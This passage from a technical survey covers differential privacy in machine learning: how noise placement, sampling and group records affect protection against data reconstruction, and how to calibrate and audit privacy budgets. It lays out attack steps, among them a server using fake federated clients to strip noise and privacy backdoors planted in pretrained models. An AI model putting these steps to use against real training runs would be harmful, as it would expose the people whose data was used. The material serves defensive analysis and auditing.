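Every bound so far assumes that training added the stated noise, drew its batches at random, and treated all data that needs protecting together as a single record. If any of these assumptions is false, the bound does not apply to the actual training run.

### Three places to add the noise

In federated learning, clients may not trust the server that coordinates them, so it matters who adds the noise. Under *central DP*, clients send their updates and the server adds noise to the sum. This protects clients from each other and from anyone who later obtains the model, but not from the server. Under *local DP*, each client adds enough noise to protect itself before sending its update, so it does not have to trust anyone else. However, the noise from all the clients accumulates in the sum and makes the model less accurate.

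*Distributed DP* is meant to match the accuracy of central DP without a trusted server. Each client adds a small share of the noise and sends its update through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In the version that Boenisch and colleagues attack, each of M clients adds noise with standard deviation σC/√(M − 1) to every coordinate. One client's share gives little protection on its own, but the total noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about σC.

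| Arrangement | Who adds the noise | Whom a client must trust | Noise in the sum of 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central DP | The server | The server | σC |
| Local DP | Each client, in full | Nobody else | 10σC |
| Distributed DP | Each client, a share | The other clients, to add their shares | about σC |

### A server that supplies the other clients

The server usually decides which clients take part in a round, and it can create some of them itself. Boenisch and colleagues combine these two powers:

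1. The server adds fake clients to the pool.
2. For one round, it selects a single real client, the target, and fills the remaining places with fakes.
3. It sends out a model with altered weights, which make many first-layer units respond to only one or a few of the target's examples.
4. The target computes its gradient, clips it and adds its share of the noise. The fake clients send zeros.
5. Secure aggregation correctly adds everything up. The sum is the target's update plus the target's own share of the noise.
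6. The server reads examples off the gradient by dividing weight gradients by bias gradients, as in the first section.

With 100 clients in the round, the remaining noise has about a tenth of the intended standard deviation, so ρ is about 100 times as large as the server claimed. The table applies the earlier formulas to the worst case, in which one CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values fills the whole clipped update. Each cell gives the intended value, then the actual one.

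| Noise multiplier σ | ρ for one update | Highest expected correlation | Highest chance of picking from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 1 | 0.005 → 0.5 | 0.2% → 1.8% | 11.9% → 38.9% |
| 1 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 50 | 1.8% → 17.8% | 38.9% → over 99.9% |
| 0.1 → 0.01 | 50 → 5,000 | 17.8% → 87.5% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |

Boenisch and colleagues ran their main image tests at the settings in the last row, with σ = 0.1 and 100 clients, and recovered recognisable CIFAR-10 pictures. The same picture often appeared in the gradients of several units, so they grouped similar reconstructions and averaged each group to reduce the noise. But at σ = 0.1 the guarantee was weak even with every share of the noise present. At σ = 1, a single round would reveal much less of an unknown picture, although an attacker with a shortlist could already identify it. A server that selected the same client for 100 such rounds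 could in principle use averaging to raise the figure from 17.8% to 87.5%.

They also varied the number of honest clients in a round of 50, with 20 pictures per client. When every client except the target was fake, the server could isolate 86.7% of the target's pictures, according to their table (their text gives 95%). The share fell to 40% with ten honest clients, including the target, and to zero with 40 honest clients. These percentages count every picture that no other picture overlapped, however noisy it was. Even when the target was the only honest client, the average signal-to-noise ratio was only 0.015, so many of the isolated pictures were probably unrecognisable.

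The attack also worked on text. For film reviews, the server recovered noisy word vectors and replaced each with the nearest one in the vocabulary. Recovery stayed high under noise, except when the model already classified a review correctly, so the review's gradient was close to zero. For emails and text messages, recovery fell as the noise grew, and fell faster for text messages.

Few people could run such an attack, but the operator of a large system could. Boenisch and colleagues point out that Google researchers once added 189 artificial devices to the live training of Google's keyboard for a research project. They also worry that a small group of employees could alter the code together.

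An earlier attack by Pasquini and colleagues bypassed secure aggregation by having the server send different models to different clients, so that only the target's gradient was non-zero. The honest clients still added noise to their zero gradients, so the full σC protected the target and the attack stayed within the stated DP bound. The fake-client attack exceeds the stated bound because that bound counts noise the fake clients never added. The target's own share of the noise still gives a valid bound, but it is 100 times weaker in ρ.

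### Proposed remedies

Boenisch and colleagues advise clients to take part only if they trust the server or can add the full noise themselves. They also consider letting clients choose which rounds to join, which would stop the server from isolating one of them, and using trusted hardware to prevent the server from altering the model. A protocol in which the parties jointly add enough noise before the server sees the sum would address the cause most directly. In 2023, Boenisch and colleagues knew of no such protocol for gradients and expected the overhead to be prohibitive.

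Making every client prove that it added noise would not be enough, because the noise must also be unknown to the attacker. The server's fake clients could generate the required noise and report its values to the server, which would subtract them.

Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, address a related problem, in which several servers add the noise and an outside analyst wants to check it. Dishonest servers may draw from the wrong distribution, or coordinate so that each server's noise looks right on its own but the total does not. Sun and He's protocol has the servers prove cryptographically that they sampled correctly, and generates these proofs between 50 and 4 million times faster than an earlier scheme. However, it tolerates only a limited number of colluding servers, and it uses discrete Laplace noise rather than DP-SGD's Gaussian noise. Other researchers have built such proofs for DP-SGD,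 but according to Sun and He, the privacy loss from rounding errors in those systems is unresolved.

Clients can more easily defend themselves against a malicious choice of model or query. In *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for private statistics, each client calculates how much its data could change the answer and sets its noise accordingly, so a malicious query cannot weaken the guarantee. Clipping gives the same protection in DP-SGD because it limits the size of each example's gradient, whatever weights the server sends.

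### Leakage from one client to another

Secure aggregation does not protect against someone who can learn enough from the sum. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar et al., 2026) shows that an ordinary client can do this when training adds no noise. The client receives the shared model before and after a round, computes the average gradient from the difference, and subtracts its own contribution. In many language models, the remaining gradient reveals which words the other clients used, because only those words have non-zero rows in the input layer's gradient. The attacker assembles candidate sentences from these words and checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in the total. It then subtracts the gradients of confirmed sentences and searches again.

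In one test, four other clients each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences exactly, 51 in the first pass and 49 after subtraction. The best result on batches too large for earlier attacks was 80.2%.

Clipping alone did not change the rate of exact recovery, but adding Gaussian noise to the shared gradient reduced it from 78.1% to zero at every noise level tested. This is encouraging for central DP, because an honest server could add that noise before sending out the model. But Shrikanth and colleagues do not convert the noise levels into a privacy budget, and their attack is unusually fragile because even faint noise makes every row of the gradient non-zero, which hides the list of words. A version designed for noisy gradients might still work at the lowest noise levels.

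### Corrupted starting models

Many developers fine-tune a model they have downloaded. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, show that whoever supplied it can arrange for the fine-tuned weights to store training examples. The attacker alters the model once and never sees a gradient. The difficulty is that later training steps would normally overwrite whatever an early step stored, so they build units that work only once:

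1. The attacker sets a unit's weights so that only a few training inputs activate it.
2. When an input does so, the gradient step adds a multiple of that input to the unit's weights.
3. A very large weight further along makes this step big enough to switch the unit off for all later inputs.
4. After fine-tuning, the attacker subtracts the original weights and reads off the input.

The unit switches off correctly if the model misclassifies the input, which happens with probability about 1 − 1/K for K classes. Most of the pictures recovered from a small network with 64 such units, trained on CIFAR-10, were indistinguishable from the originals. The attack also recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from a vision transformer and recovered questions nearly perfectly from BERT. For a small network, an attacker who could only query the finished model reconstructed a picture with fewer than 10,000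 queries.

All these reconstructions came from training without DP. Noise would badly damage the single-use design, because the picture enters the weights once while noise enters at every step. Over 1,000 full-batch steps at σ = 1, accumulated noise would limit the correlation for a CIFAR-10 picture to about 0.06%. A model that leaked the same picture at every step could reach 50%, but those settings give a ρ of 500. At ρ = 1.05, even the repeated leak could reach only 2.6%.

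Feng and Tramèr tested DP-SGD with a membership attack instead. They gave the model a unit that responds strongly to one chosen record and to nothing else. Whenever training uses that record, nearly all of the record's clipped gradient goes into this unit's weights, which is the worst case the privacy proof allows for. An attacker who only queried the final model could then learn almost as much about the record's membership as the proof permits.

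This attack stays within the DP bound, which holds for any starting weights that do not depend on the private data. But it removes the extra protection that developers often expect from hiding the intermediate models. Feng and Tramèr conclude that budgets above about ε = 8, which one production system has used, are unsafe when the supplier of the model is untrusted. That conclusion follows for membership inference, but a record that is hard to guess still has the protection against reconstruction described in the earlier sections.

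A concurrent paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), also poisons pre-trained models to strengthen membership inference. Feng and Tramèr describe its attack as easier to mount but less damaging than theirs. Sami and colleagues' poisoned adapters, discussed in the section on architecture, are a later example of the same risk, but their attacker also needs to see a client's gradient.

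### Several records from one person

A privacy budget applies to a unit of data, which in DP-SGD is normally one training example. Terminology can obscure this. For example, *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) uses "user" to mean one example's contribution. A person with k photographs in the dataset accounts for k units.

If all k gradients point in the same direction, removing the person changes the clipped sum by kC instead of C. The noise is still σC, so the effective noise multiplier falls to σ/k, and ρ rises from T/(2σ²) to k²T/(2σ²). For any zCDP algorithm, going from one record to k records multiplies ρ by at most k². The table starts from ρ = 1.05 per record and assumes full-batch training with k identical pictures of 3,072 values each.

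| Copies k | ρ for the group | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest expected correlation | Highest chance of picking from ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 8 | 2.6% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 18 | 5.2% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 105 | about 175 | 25.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 10,500 | about 11,200 | 93.4% | over 99.9% |

If an image appears twice in the training data, an attacker can probably identify it from a short list. Reconstructing it without a list takes far more copies, but an image that someone has reposted 100 times could be plainly visible at a privacy budget that hides an image used once.

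Photographs of the same person are rarely identical, so their gradients usually fall somewhere between orthogonal and identical. If k clipped gradients have pairwise cosine similarity s, the squared length of their sum is at most (k + k(k − 1)s)C². In full-batch training, ten orthogonal gradients raise ρ from 1.05 to 10.5. Ten gradients with a similarity of 0.9 raise it to about 96, nearly the hundredfold increase that identical gradients would produce. The attacker gains most on what the photographs share, such as the face, and less on the background of any one of them.

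Random sampling does not remove the problem of repeated records, because copies put the picture in more batches. At q = 0.01, ten copies seldom land in the same batch, but about 9.6% of batches contain the picture, compared with 1% for a single copy. By the approximation in the first section, sampling the picture ten times as often multiplies ε by about ten.

Developers can make the person the unit of privacy by summing each person's gradients at each step and clipping the sum to C. In federated learning, clipping a client's whole update does this for all the records on one device. Alternatively, developers can limit the number of records per person, or multiply σ by the largest k they want to cover. None of these measures covers copies that belong to other people, such as a family photograph that five relatives uploaded or a password quoted throughout an email thread.

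Filtering out duplicates before training helps with such cases, but the filter can weaken the privacy guarantee. If it deletes every picture that closely resembles another, adding one photograph to the dataset could remove several others from training. Two datasets that differed by one record before filtering may then differ by many afterwards, so the privacy analysis has to include the filter.

### Shuffled batches with the wrong formula

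The usual formula for ε assumes *Poisson sampling*, the independent sampling described in the first section. Much training code instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal-sized batches, which is faster on modern hardware, so every record appears exactly once per pass through the data. Researchers have often trained this way but reported the ε for Poisson sampling.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference. They simulated training many times with and without a target record, had an attacker guess which runs included it, and computed the smallest ε consistent with the attacker's error rates. They did this for 101 combinations of settings from two earlier papers, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The measured ε was well above the Poisson figure in two-thirds of the combinations. The table gives the largest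 gap for each dataset.

| Dataset | ε under the Poisson formula | Measured ε (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| Persona-Chat (text) | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| QNLI (text) | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |

Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record. At ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the simple bound κe^ε + δ limits the attacker's success to 0.003%. At ε = 12.73, it allows up to 34%. The 0.003% limit is therefore no longer a valid guarantee, although the measurement does not show that any attack would succeed 34% of the time.

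The gaps in the table come from a simplified version of DP-SGD in which the attacker chooses every record's gradient. The target's gradient points in the opposite direction to all the others, which makes the target's batch easier to find. When Annamalai and colleagues audited a real network with a supposed ε of 1 and batches of 100, they still measured an ε of about 3.5 when the attacker could insert one extra gradient into each batch. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε was lower than the Poisson formula allows. Larger batches also narrowed the gap, with a measured ε of 0.96 for batches of 1,000. Shuffling has therefore broken the stated guarantee, but no one has yet shown that it helps a weaker attacker.

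Some programs also shuffle badly. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the measured ε was 0.09 with ordinary shuffling, but 0.29 when the 10,000 records were shuffled only within blocks of 1,000. It rose to 1.00 when batches were formed first and only their order was shuffled, because the same records always stayed together. Annamalai and colleagues found this last mistake in about 2.6% of the relevant public code files, though in projects for training without DP.

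One solution is to sample as the formula assumes. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) describe a way to run Poisson sampling on very large datasets. They also proved that shuffling can leak substantially more over several passes. Another solution is *random allocation*, which assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps and keeps batch sizes nearly constant. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) gives a tight analysis of this method. According to Che and Xu, no tight analysis of shuffling exists yet.

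Even for random allocation, Che and Xu prove that developers can reuse only some of the Poisson formulas. Bounds on the Rényi divergence at whole-number orders of 2 and above carry over when measuring how visible a record's presence is. The full curve relating ε to δ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bourne and Allison use to bound the information a run reveals, do not carry over. The error for the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be tiny. For a record used once in 100 steps at σ = 1, Che and Xu's approximation gives less than 0.0001 nats of extra leakage.

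Programming errors can also invalidate a privacy budget. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations of the stated guarantees. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the output of each noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset and substitutes the recorded outputs. If the supposedly private part of the calculation still differs between the two runs, data has bypassed the noise. The tool also checks whether one record can change the input to a noise-adding step by more than the program assumes, which would make the noise too small for the stated ε.

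## Choosing noise for a stated reconstruction risk

Developers usually choose how much noise to add by picking a familiar ε, such as 1 or 8, and deriving the noise level σ from it. But the same ε permits very different rates of reconstruction, so a developer mainly worried about reconstruction can instead start from a tolerable success rate and calculate σ from that.

### From a tolerated success rate to a noise level

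For full-batch training, the exact Gaussian bound from the section on privacy budgets makes this a short calculation. An attacker with baseline success κ succeeds with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ). Setting this equal to a tolerated rate γ and solving for σ gives

σ = √T / (Φ⁻¹(γ) − Φ⁻¹(κ)).

If a run has T = 100 steps, the attacker has ten equally likely candidates, and the developer will accept a 20% success rate, then Φ⁻¹(0.2) = −0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.282, so σ = 10/0.440, or about 22.7. If the attacker instead has 10,000 equally likely candidates and the developer will accept a 1% success rate, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.0001) = −3.719, so σ = 10/1.393, or about 7.2.

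| Goal | σ | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest chance of picking from ten | Highest accuracy of a membership test at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20% with ten candidates | 22.7 | 0.10 | about 1.7 | 20% | 58.7% |
| At most 1% with 10,000 candidates | 7.2 | 0.97 | about 6.5 | 54% | 75.7% |

The 1% target needs less than a third as much noise as the 20% target, although it looks stricter. This is because it lets the attacker's chance of success rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, while the 20% target only lets it double. Most of the protection at σ = 7.2 comes from the length of the list, and an attacker who narrows the list to ten names can succeed up to 54% of the time.

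Both noise levels still allow some membership inference. If an attacker accepts only one false alarm per 1,000 non-members, the best possible test detects 0.4% of members at σ = 22.7 and 4.5% at σ = 7.2. The weaker noise would be hard to justify for a clinic whose patient list is itself secret.

### One bound for three kinds of attack

The same method works for other harms and for training that samples its batches. In *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and colleagues base it on the *trade-off function* f. For each false-alarm rate α, f(α) is the lowest rate of missed members that any membership test can achieve. They prove that an informed adversary with baseline success κ succeeds with probability at most

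1 − f(κ).

The argument is the same as for the blow-up function, with κ as the false-alarm rate. It holds whatever the attacker guesses, whether a whole record, a single attribute such as a diagnosis, or a description that fits the target and none of the known records, which is how Kulynych and colleagues define re-identification. For full-batch training, the bound is the Gaussian formula above. With sampling, a developer can compute f numerically from the full curve of (ε, δ) pairs and search for the smallest σ that meets the target risk.

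A developer who can't estimate κ can use the worst case. The *total variation* of the training algorithm is the largest gap between 1 − f(κ) and κ over all κ, and it limits how many percentage points any attack can gain. For full-batch training, it equals 2Φ(√T/(2σ)) − 1, so keeping it to 15 percentage points over 100 steps requires σ ≈ 26.4.

Kulynych and colleagues estimate that their bound permits about 20% less noise than the older bounds at the same risk. The ten-candidate case agrees, since the bound from ρ in the section on privacy budgets would require σ ≈ 28.4 instead of 22.7. For 10,000 candidates the saving is only about 10%. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, with the attacker's worst-case gain set at 15 points, the lower noise raised accuracy from 52%, close to guessing, to 70%.

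They also reanalysed the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard conversion from ε, an attacker's success rate could rise by more than 99 percentage points. The trade-off function limits the rise to 52 points, even at the baseline most favourable to the attacker. If the release behaves like Gaussian noise with the same worst case, an attacker who would guess a record correctly one time in 10,000 without the release could reach only about 1% with it.

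### Counting only what participation adds

An attack's success rate can be high for reasons unrelated to whether the target is in the data. *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* (Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack that does not use the private model, so more noise could not have lowered its success rate. The attack learns from public records how people's attributes are related, then uses those relationships to predict a person's race or ethnicity. It was right 81% of the time for race in census data and 73% of the time for ethnicity in hospital data.

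They propose calibrating to *reconstruction advantage* instead. This is the attacker's success rate when the target is in the training data, minus the success rate against the same target when a random record from the population takes the target's place. For the attack on public records, the advantage is zero. To choose the noise, a developer:

1. decides which information is private and which the attacker may already know about the target;
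2. writes down the attacker's prior, or assumes the worst one;
3. computes the largest possible advantage for a given σ;
4. raises or lowers σ until that advantage equals the tolerated risk.

With 100 full-batch steps, ten candidates and a tolerated advantage of ten points, their formula gives σ = 22, close to the 22.7 above. That formula assumes the attacker has no information specific to the target. The corresponding formula with no limit on what the attacker may know about the target requires a σ of about 36.

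Both figures rely on Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' formula, which compares datasets that differ by one replaced record and assumes that the replacement moves the clipped sum by at most C. Two gradients that point in opposite directions can move it by 2C, so a strict worst-case guarantee requires twice the noise. For ten equally likely candidates, σ = 22.7 limits the advantage to ten points without that assumption.

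Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also report attacks that exceed the bounds on reconstruction robustness. In a test on handwritten digits with eight candidates, they told the attacker which digit the target showed, and the attack succeeded more often than the limit for κ = 1/8 allows. This result is consistent with the bound, because knowing the digit raises κ above 1/8. But a developer can easily set κ too low by estimating it from the general population when real attackers know something about the individual.

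The matching attack of Hayes and colleagues falls a little short of the bound, and they left open whether a better attack could close the gap. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues prove that no attack can do better than the matching attack for full-batch training with equally likely candidates and gradients of equal length. In that setting, the gap exists because the bound is loose.

### Less noise for a narrower guarantee

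Ordinary DP has to hide the replacement of a record by any other, however different. In *Ball Differential Privacy*, Margaryan and Gupta (2026) argue that much of the noise this requires is unnecessary, because an attacker who wants an accurate reconstruction must distinguish the target from similar records. Their definition, Ball-DP, applies the usual (ε, δ) condition only to swaps between records that have the same label and lie within a distance r of each other. They measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a public model computes from each text or picture.

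They fit a simple classifier to the embeddings and add Gaussian noise once, to the trained weights. With n records and a penalty of strength λ on large weights, a permitted swap moves the weights of their main classifier by at most 2r/(2 + λn), so halving r halves the noise. Accuracy was higher than under ordinary DP on all seven datasets when ε = 2 and r was the median distance between records with the same label. The gain was 36.5 points on BANKING77, a set of customer questions to a bank, but only 0.6 points on a set of news articles.

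Ball-DP's full guarantee does not cover records outside the ball. At the median radius, about half of all same-label pairs are too far apart to be covered. For a pair twice the radius apart, ε roughly doubles. Ball-DP also does not hide a record's label or whether the record was present at all. The radius must be public or come from a private calculation, because a radius computed from the training data without privacy protection could reveal information about that data.

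For ten candidates inside the ball, the limit on an attacker's success is the same as under ordinary DP: 20% at ε = 2, 33% at ε = 4 and 60% at ε = 8. In tests at ε = 8, attackers identified the right record slightly more often under Ball-DP on all seven datasets, for example 38% against 28% on CIFAR-10, although the candidate lists were not identical. Margaryan and Gupta did not test lists that included candidates outside the ball, where Ball-DP is weakest. They have not extended the method to DP-SGD.

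Another option is to change the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise changes both the length and the direction of a gradient, while von Mises–Fisher noise randomly changes only the direction. Von Mises–Fisher noise satisfies *metric privacy*, a variant of DP in which the permitted ratio of probabilities grows with the distance between two inputs. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) converted the von Mises–Fisher parameter to an ordinary (ε, δ). They compared the two kinds of noise on a small digit classifier, using the gradient-inversion attack of Geiping and colleagues.

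The directional noise protected against the attack better than Gaussian noise at every ε tested, up to 173. At the weakest noise, reconstructed digits had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.24 under Gaussian noise, almost as high as with clipping alone, and 0.01 under directional noise. But at ε = 0.49, the classifier's accuracy was 87% with Gaussian noise and only 33% with directional noise. The ε values for the two kinds of noise may also not be exactly comparable, because the calculation for directional noise counts each of the three passes through the data as one release, although each pass contained about 470 steps.

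Biswas and colleagues conclude that ε is a poor guide to reconstruction when the mechanisms differ. They recommend also computing the *Bayes' capacity*, the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply any attacker's expected success. It ranges from 1, when the output reveals nothing, to the number of possible secrets, when the output reveals everything. In their tests, similar capacities gave similar reconstruction errors under both kinds of noise, but similar values of ε did not. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give a more extreme example from survey methods that randomise each person's answer. As ε grows, the attacker's advantage approaches its maximum under one method but never exceeds 50 points under another.

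### The dispute over large budgets

Many of the budgets that stop reconstruction in practice are too large for privacy theorists to consider meaningful. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), theorists favour an ε of 1 or less, while companies often use an ε above 7.

One argument for accepting a large privacy budget (ε) is that it can still stop practical attacks. Kulynych and colleagues cite a 2024 study of medical imaging by Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, and work by Hayes and colleagues, as evidence that even an ε above 10 prevents practical reconstruction. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, Lowy and colleagues likewise found that an ε of 7 or more can defend against existing membership attacks. They consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows nearly all the training data.

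A second argument for using DP even with a large budget is that the alternatives offer no guarantee. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) attributes the difficulty of choosing ε to the difficulty of quantifying privacy, not to a flaw in the definition of DP. Giving up DP would not remove that difficulty. Users of a defence without a proof learn its limits only when someone builds a better attack. The regularisation penalty that Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested, for example, did little against gradient inversion. If DP training with a large budget barely reduces accuracy, there is little reason to train without a guarantee.

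Critics worry that the label "differentially private" can mislead people. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from the inventors of differential privacy that a large ε can allow "a form of privacy theatre". It also acknowledges that the US Census Bureau found a larger ε could still protect against an actual attack.

The critics' case is strong when an attacker has a short list of candidates, because the 60% limit at ε = 8 gives little protection. It is also strong when being in the training data is itself sensitive. At ε = 8, the conversion from ε alone allows a membership test to be right more than 99% of the time. This overstates the risk for Gaussian noise, where the exact limit at δ = 10⁻⁶ is 78%, but even that limit is far too high to hide who was in the data.

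Third, atypical records can be more exposed than typical ones. Margaryan and Gupta's classifier represents each class by an average, so a record in a small class has more influence. With 10,000 records and λ = 0.01, changing the only member of a class can move the weights about 20 times as far as changing one record in a class of 1,000. A budget that covers the lone record gives the others far more protection than its ε suggests, so an attack that fails on typical records may still succeed on the lone one. Average results are therefore weak evidence that a large budget is safe for everyone.

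The two sides are partly answering different questions. A large privacy budget can justify expecting that nobody will reconstruct an unfamiliar X-ray without justifying telling a patient that their participation is secret. The evidence favours using the large budget over an unproved defence when membership is public, there are many candidates, and tests cover unusual records. If any of these conditions fails, the developer needs more noise or should not release the model.

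### What an audit adds

A privacy proof gives an upper limit on leakage, and an *audit* gives a lower limit by attacking the training run. A large gap between the two limits may mean the proof is loose or the attack is weak. If the lower limit exceeds the claimed ε, the code or the analysis is probably wrong.

The audits of shuffled training in the previous section repeated training many times, which is too expensive for large models. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, need only one run:

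1. Create many artificial records, called canaries, whose gradients have length C and each point along a single known coordinate. Include some in training and leave out the rest.
2. At every step, read the noisy gradient along each canary's coordinate, and add up the readings over the run.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the totals for the included canaries and another to the totals for the excluded ones.
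4. Report the smallest ε that is consistent with the two Gaussians at 95% confidence.

Earlier one-run audits turned each total into a yes-or-no guess about membership, which discards information. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a claimed ε of 8, the new audit found that ε was at least 6.65, while two older methods gave lower bounds of 4.70 and 3.33. Adding 5,000 canaries lowered accuracy by about one point. A better proof could therefore not reduce the claimed ε by much, at least for an attacker who sees every noisy gradient.

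Agrawal and colleagues then introduced faults on purpose, while the claimed ε stayed at 8.

| Training run | True ε | Steinke and colleagues' audit | Mahloujifar and colleagues' audit | New audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping norm | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice the planned number of steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
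| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The new audit detected all three faults. The audit by Steinke and colleagues returned an ε below 8 every time, even when the true ε was nearly 22. A result of 6.65 appears twice in the table, once for a correct run and once, from a different audit, for a run whose true ε was 12.12, so a developer who saw only that number could not tell which run it came from.

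A low result can therefore come from a weak audit as easily as from a private model. Even a strong audit can miss problems outside what it tests. For example, canaries added after a faulty preprocessing step would not reveal a leak in that step or show that one patient contributed 50 scans. The new audit also relies on the totals being close to Gaussian, which its designers checked for their own settings.

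Most audits measure membership inference, but an audit can also use a reconstruction attack. Suppose an attack picks the right record from ten equally likely candidates 55% of the time, which is 45 percentage points better than chance. If we ignore δ, a bound by Guerra-Balboa and colleagues implies that ε is at least 2.4, where neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. A developer can check this figure against the claimed privacy budget.

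### What to report

Checking a claim about reconstruction requires more than ε and δ. The table lists what a developer should publish, using the ten-candidate case as an example.

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 22.7 | With q and T, determines the whole trade-off function |
| Sampling rate q, and how the code samples | 1 (full batch) | Two runs with the same ε can differ in reconstruction risk, and shuffling can invalidate the stated ε |
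| Number of steps T | 100 | Each step gives the attacker another noisy copy |
| Unit of privacy | One person, with one record each | Several records from one person weaken the guarantee |
| What the developer releases | Every intermediate model | An attacker who sees only the final model may learn less |
| Assumed prior | Ten equally likely candidates | Sets the baseline κ |

The unit of privacy needs particular care for text. Kulynych and colleagues point out that one person's details may appear in many documents on the internet, so developers of language models often protect single documents rather than people. A 20% limit on reconstruction risk per document therefore does not guarantee the same limit per person.

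The prior is the easiest item to manipulate, because assuming a less knowledgeable attacker makes the same noise look safer. At σ = 7.2, the risk is 1% with 10,000 candidates and 54% with ten, so a developer could report only the lower figure. Kulynych and colleagues therefore want developers to justify the baseline with realistic threats. If developers publish σ, q and T, readers who doubt the prior can recalculate the risk with their own.
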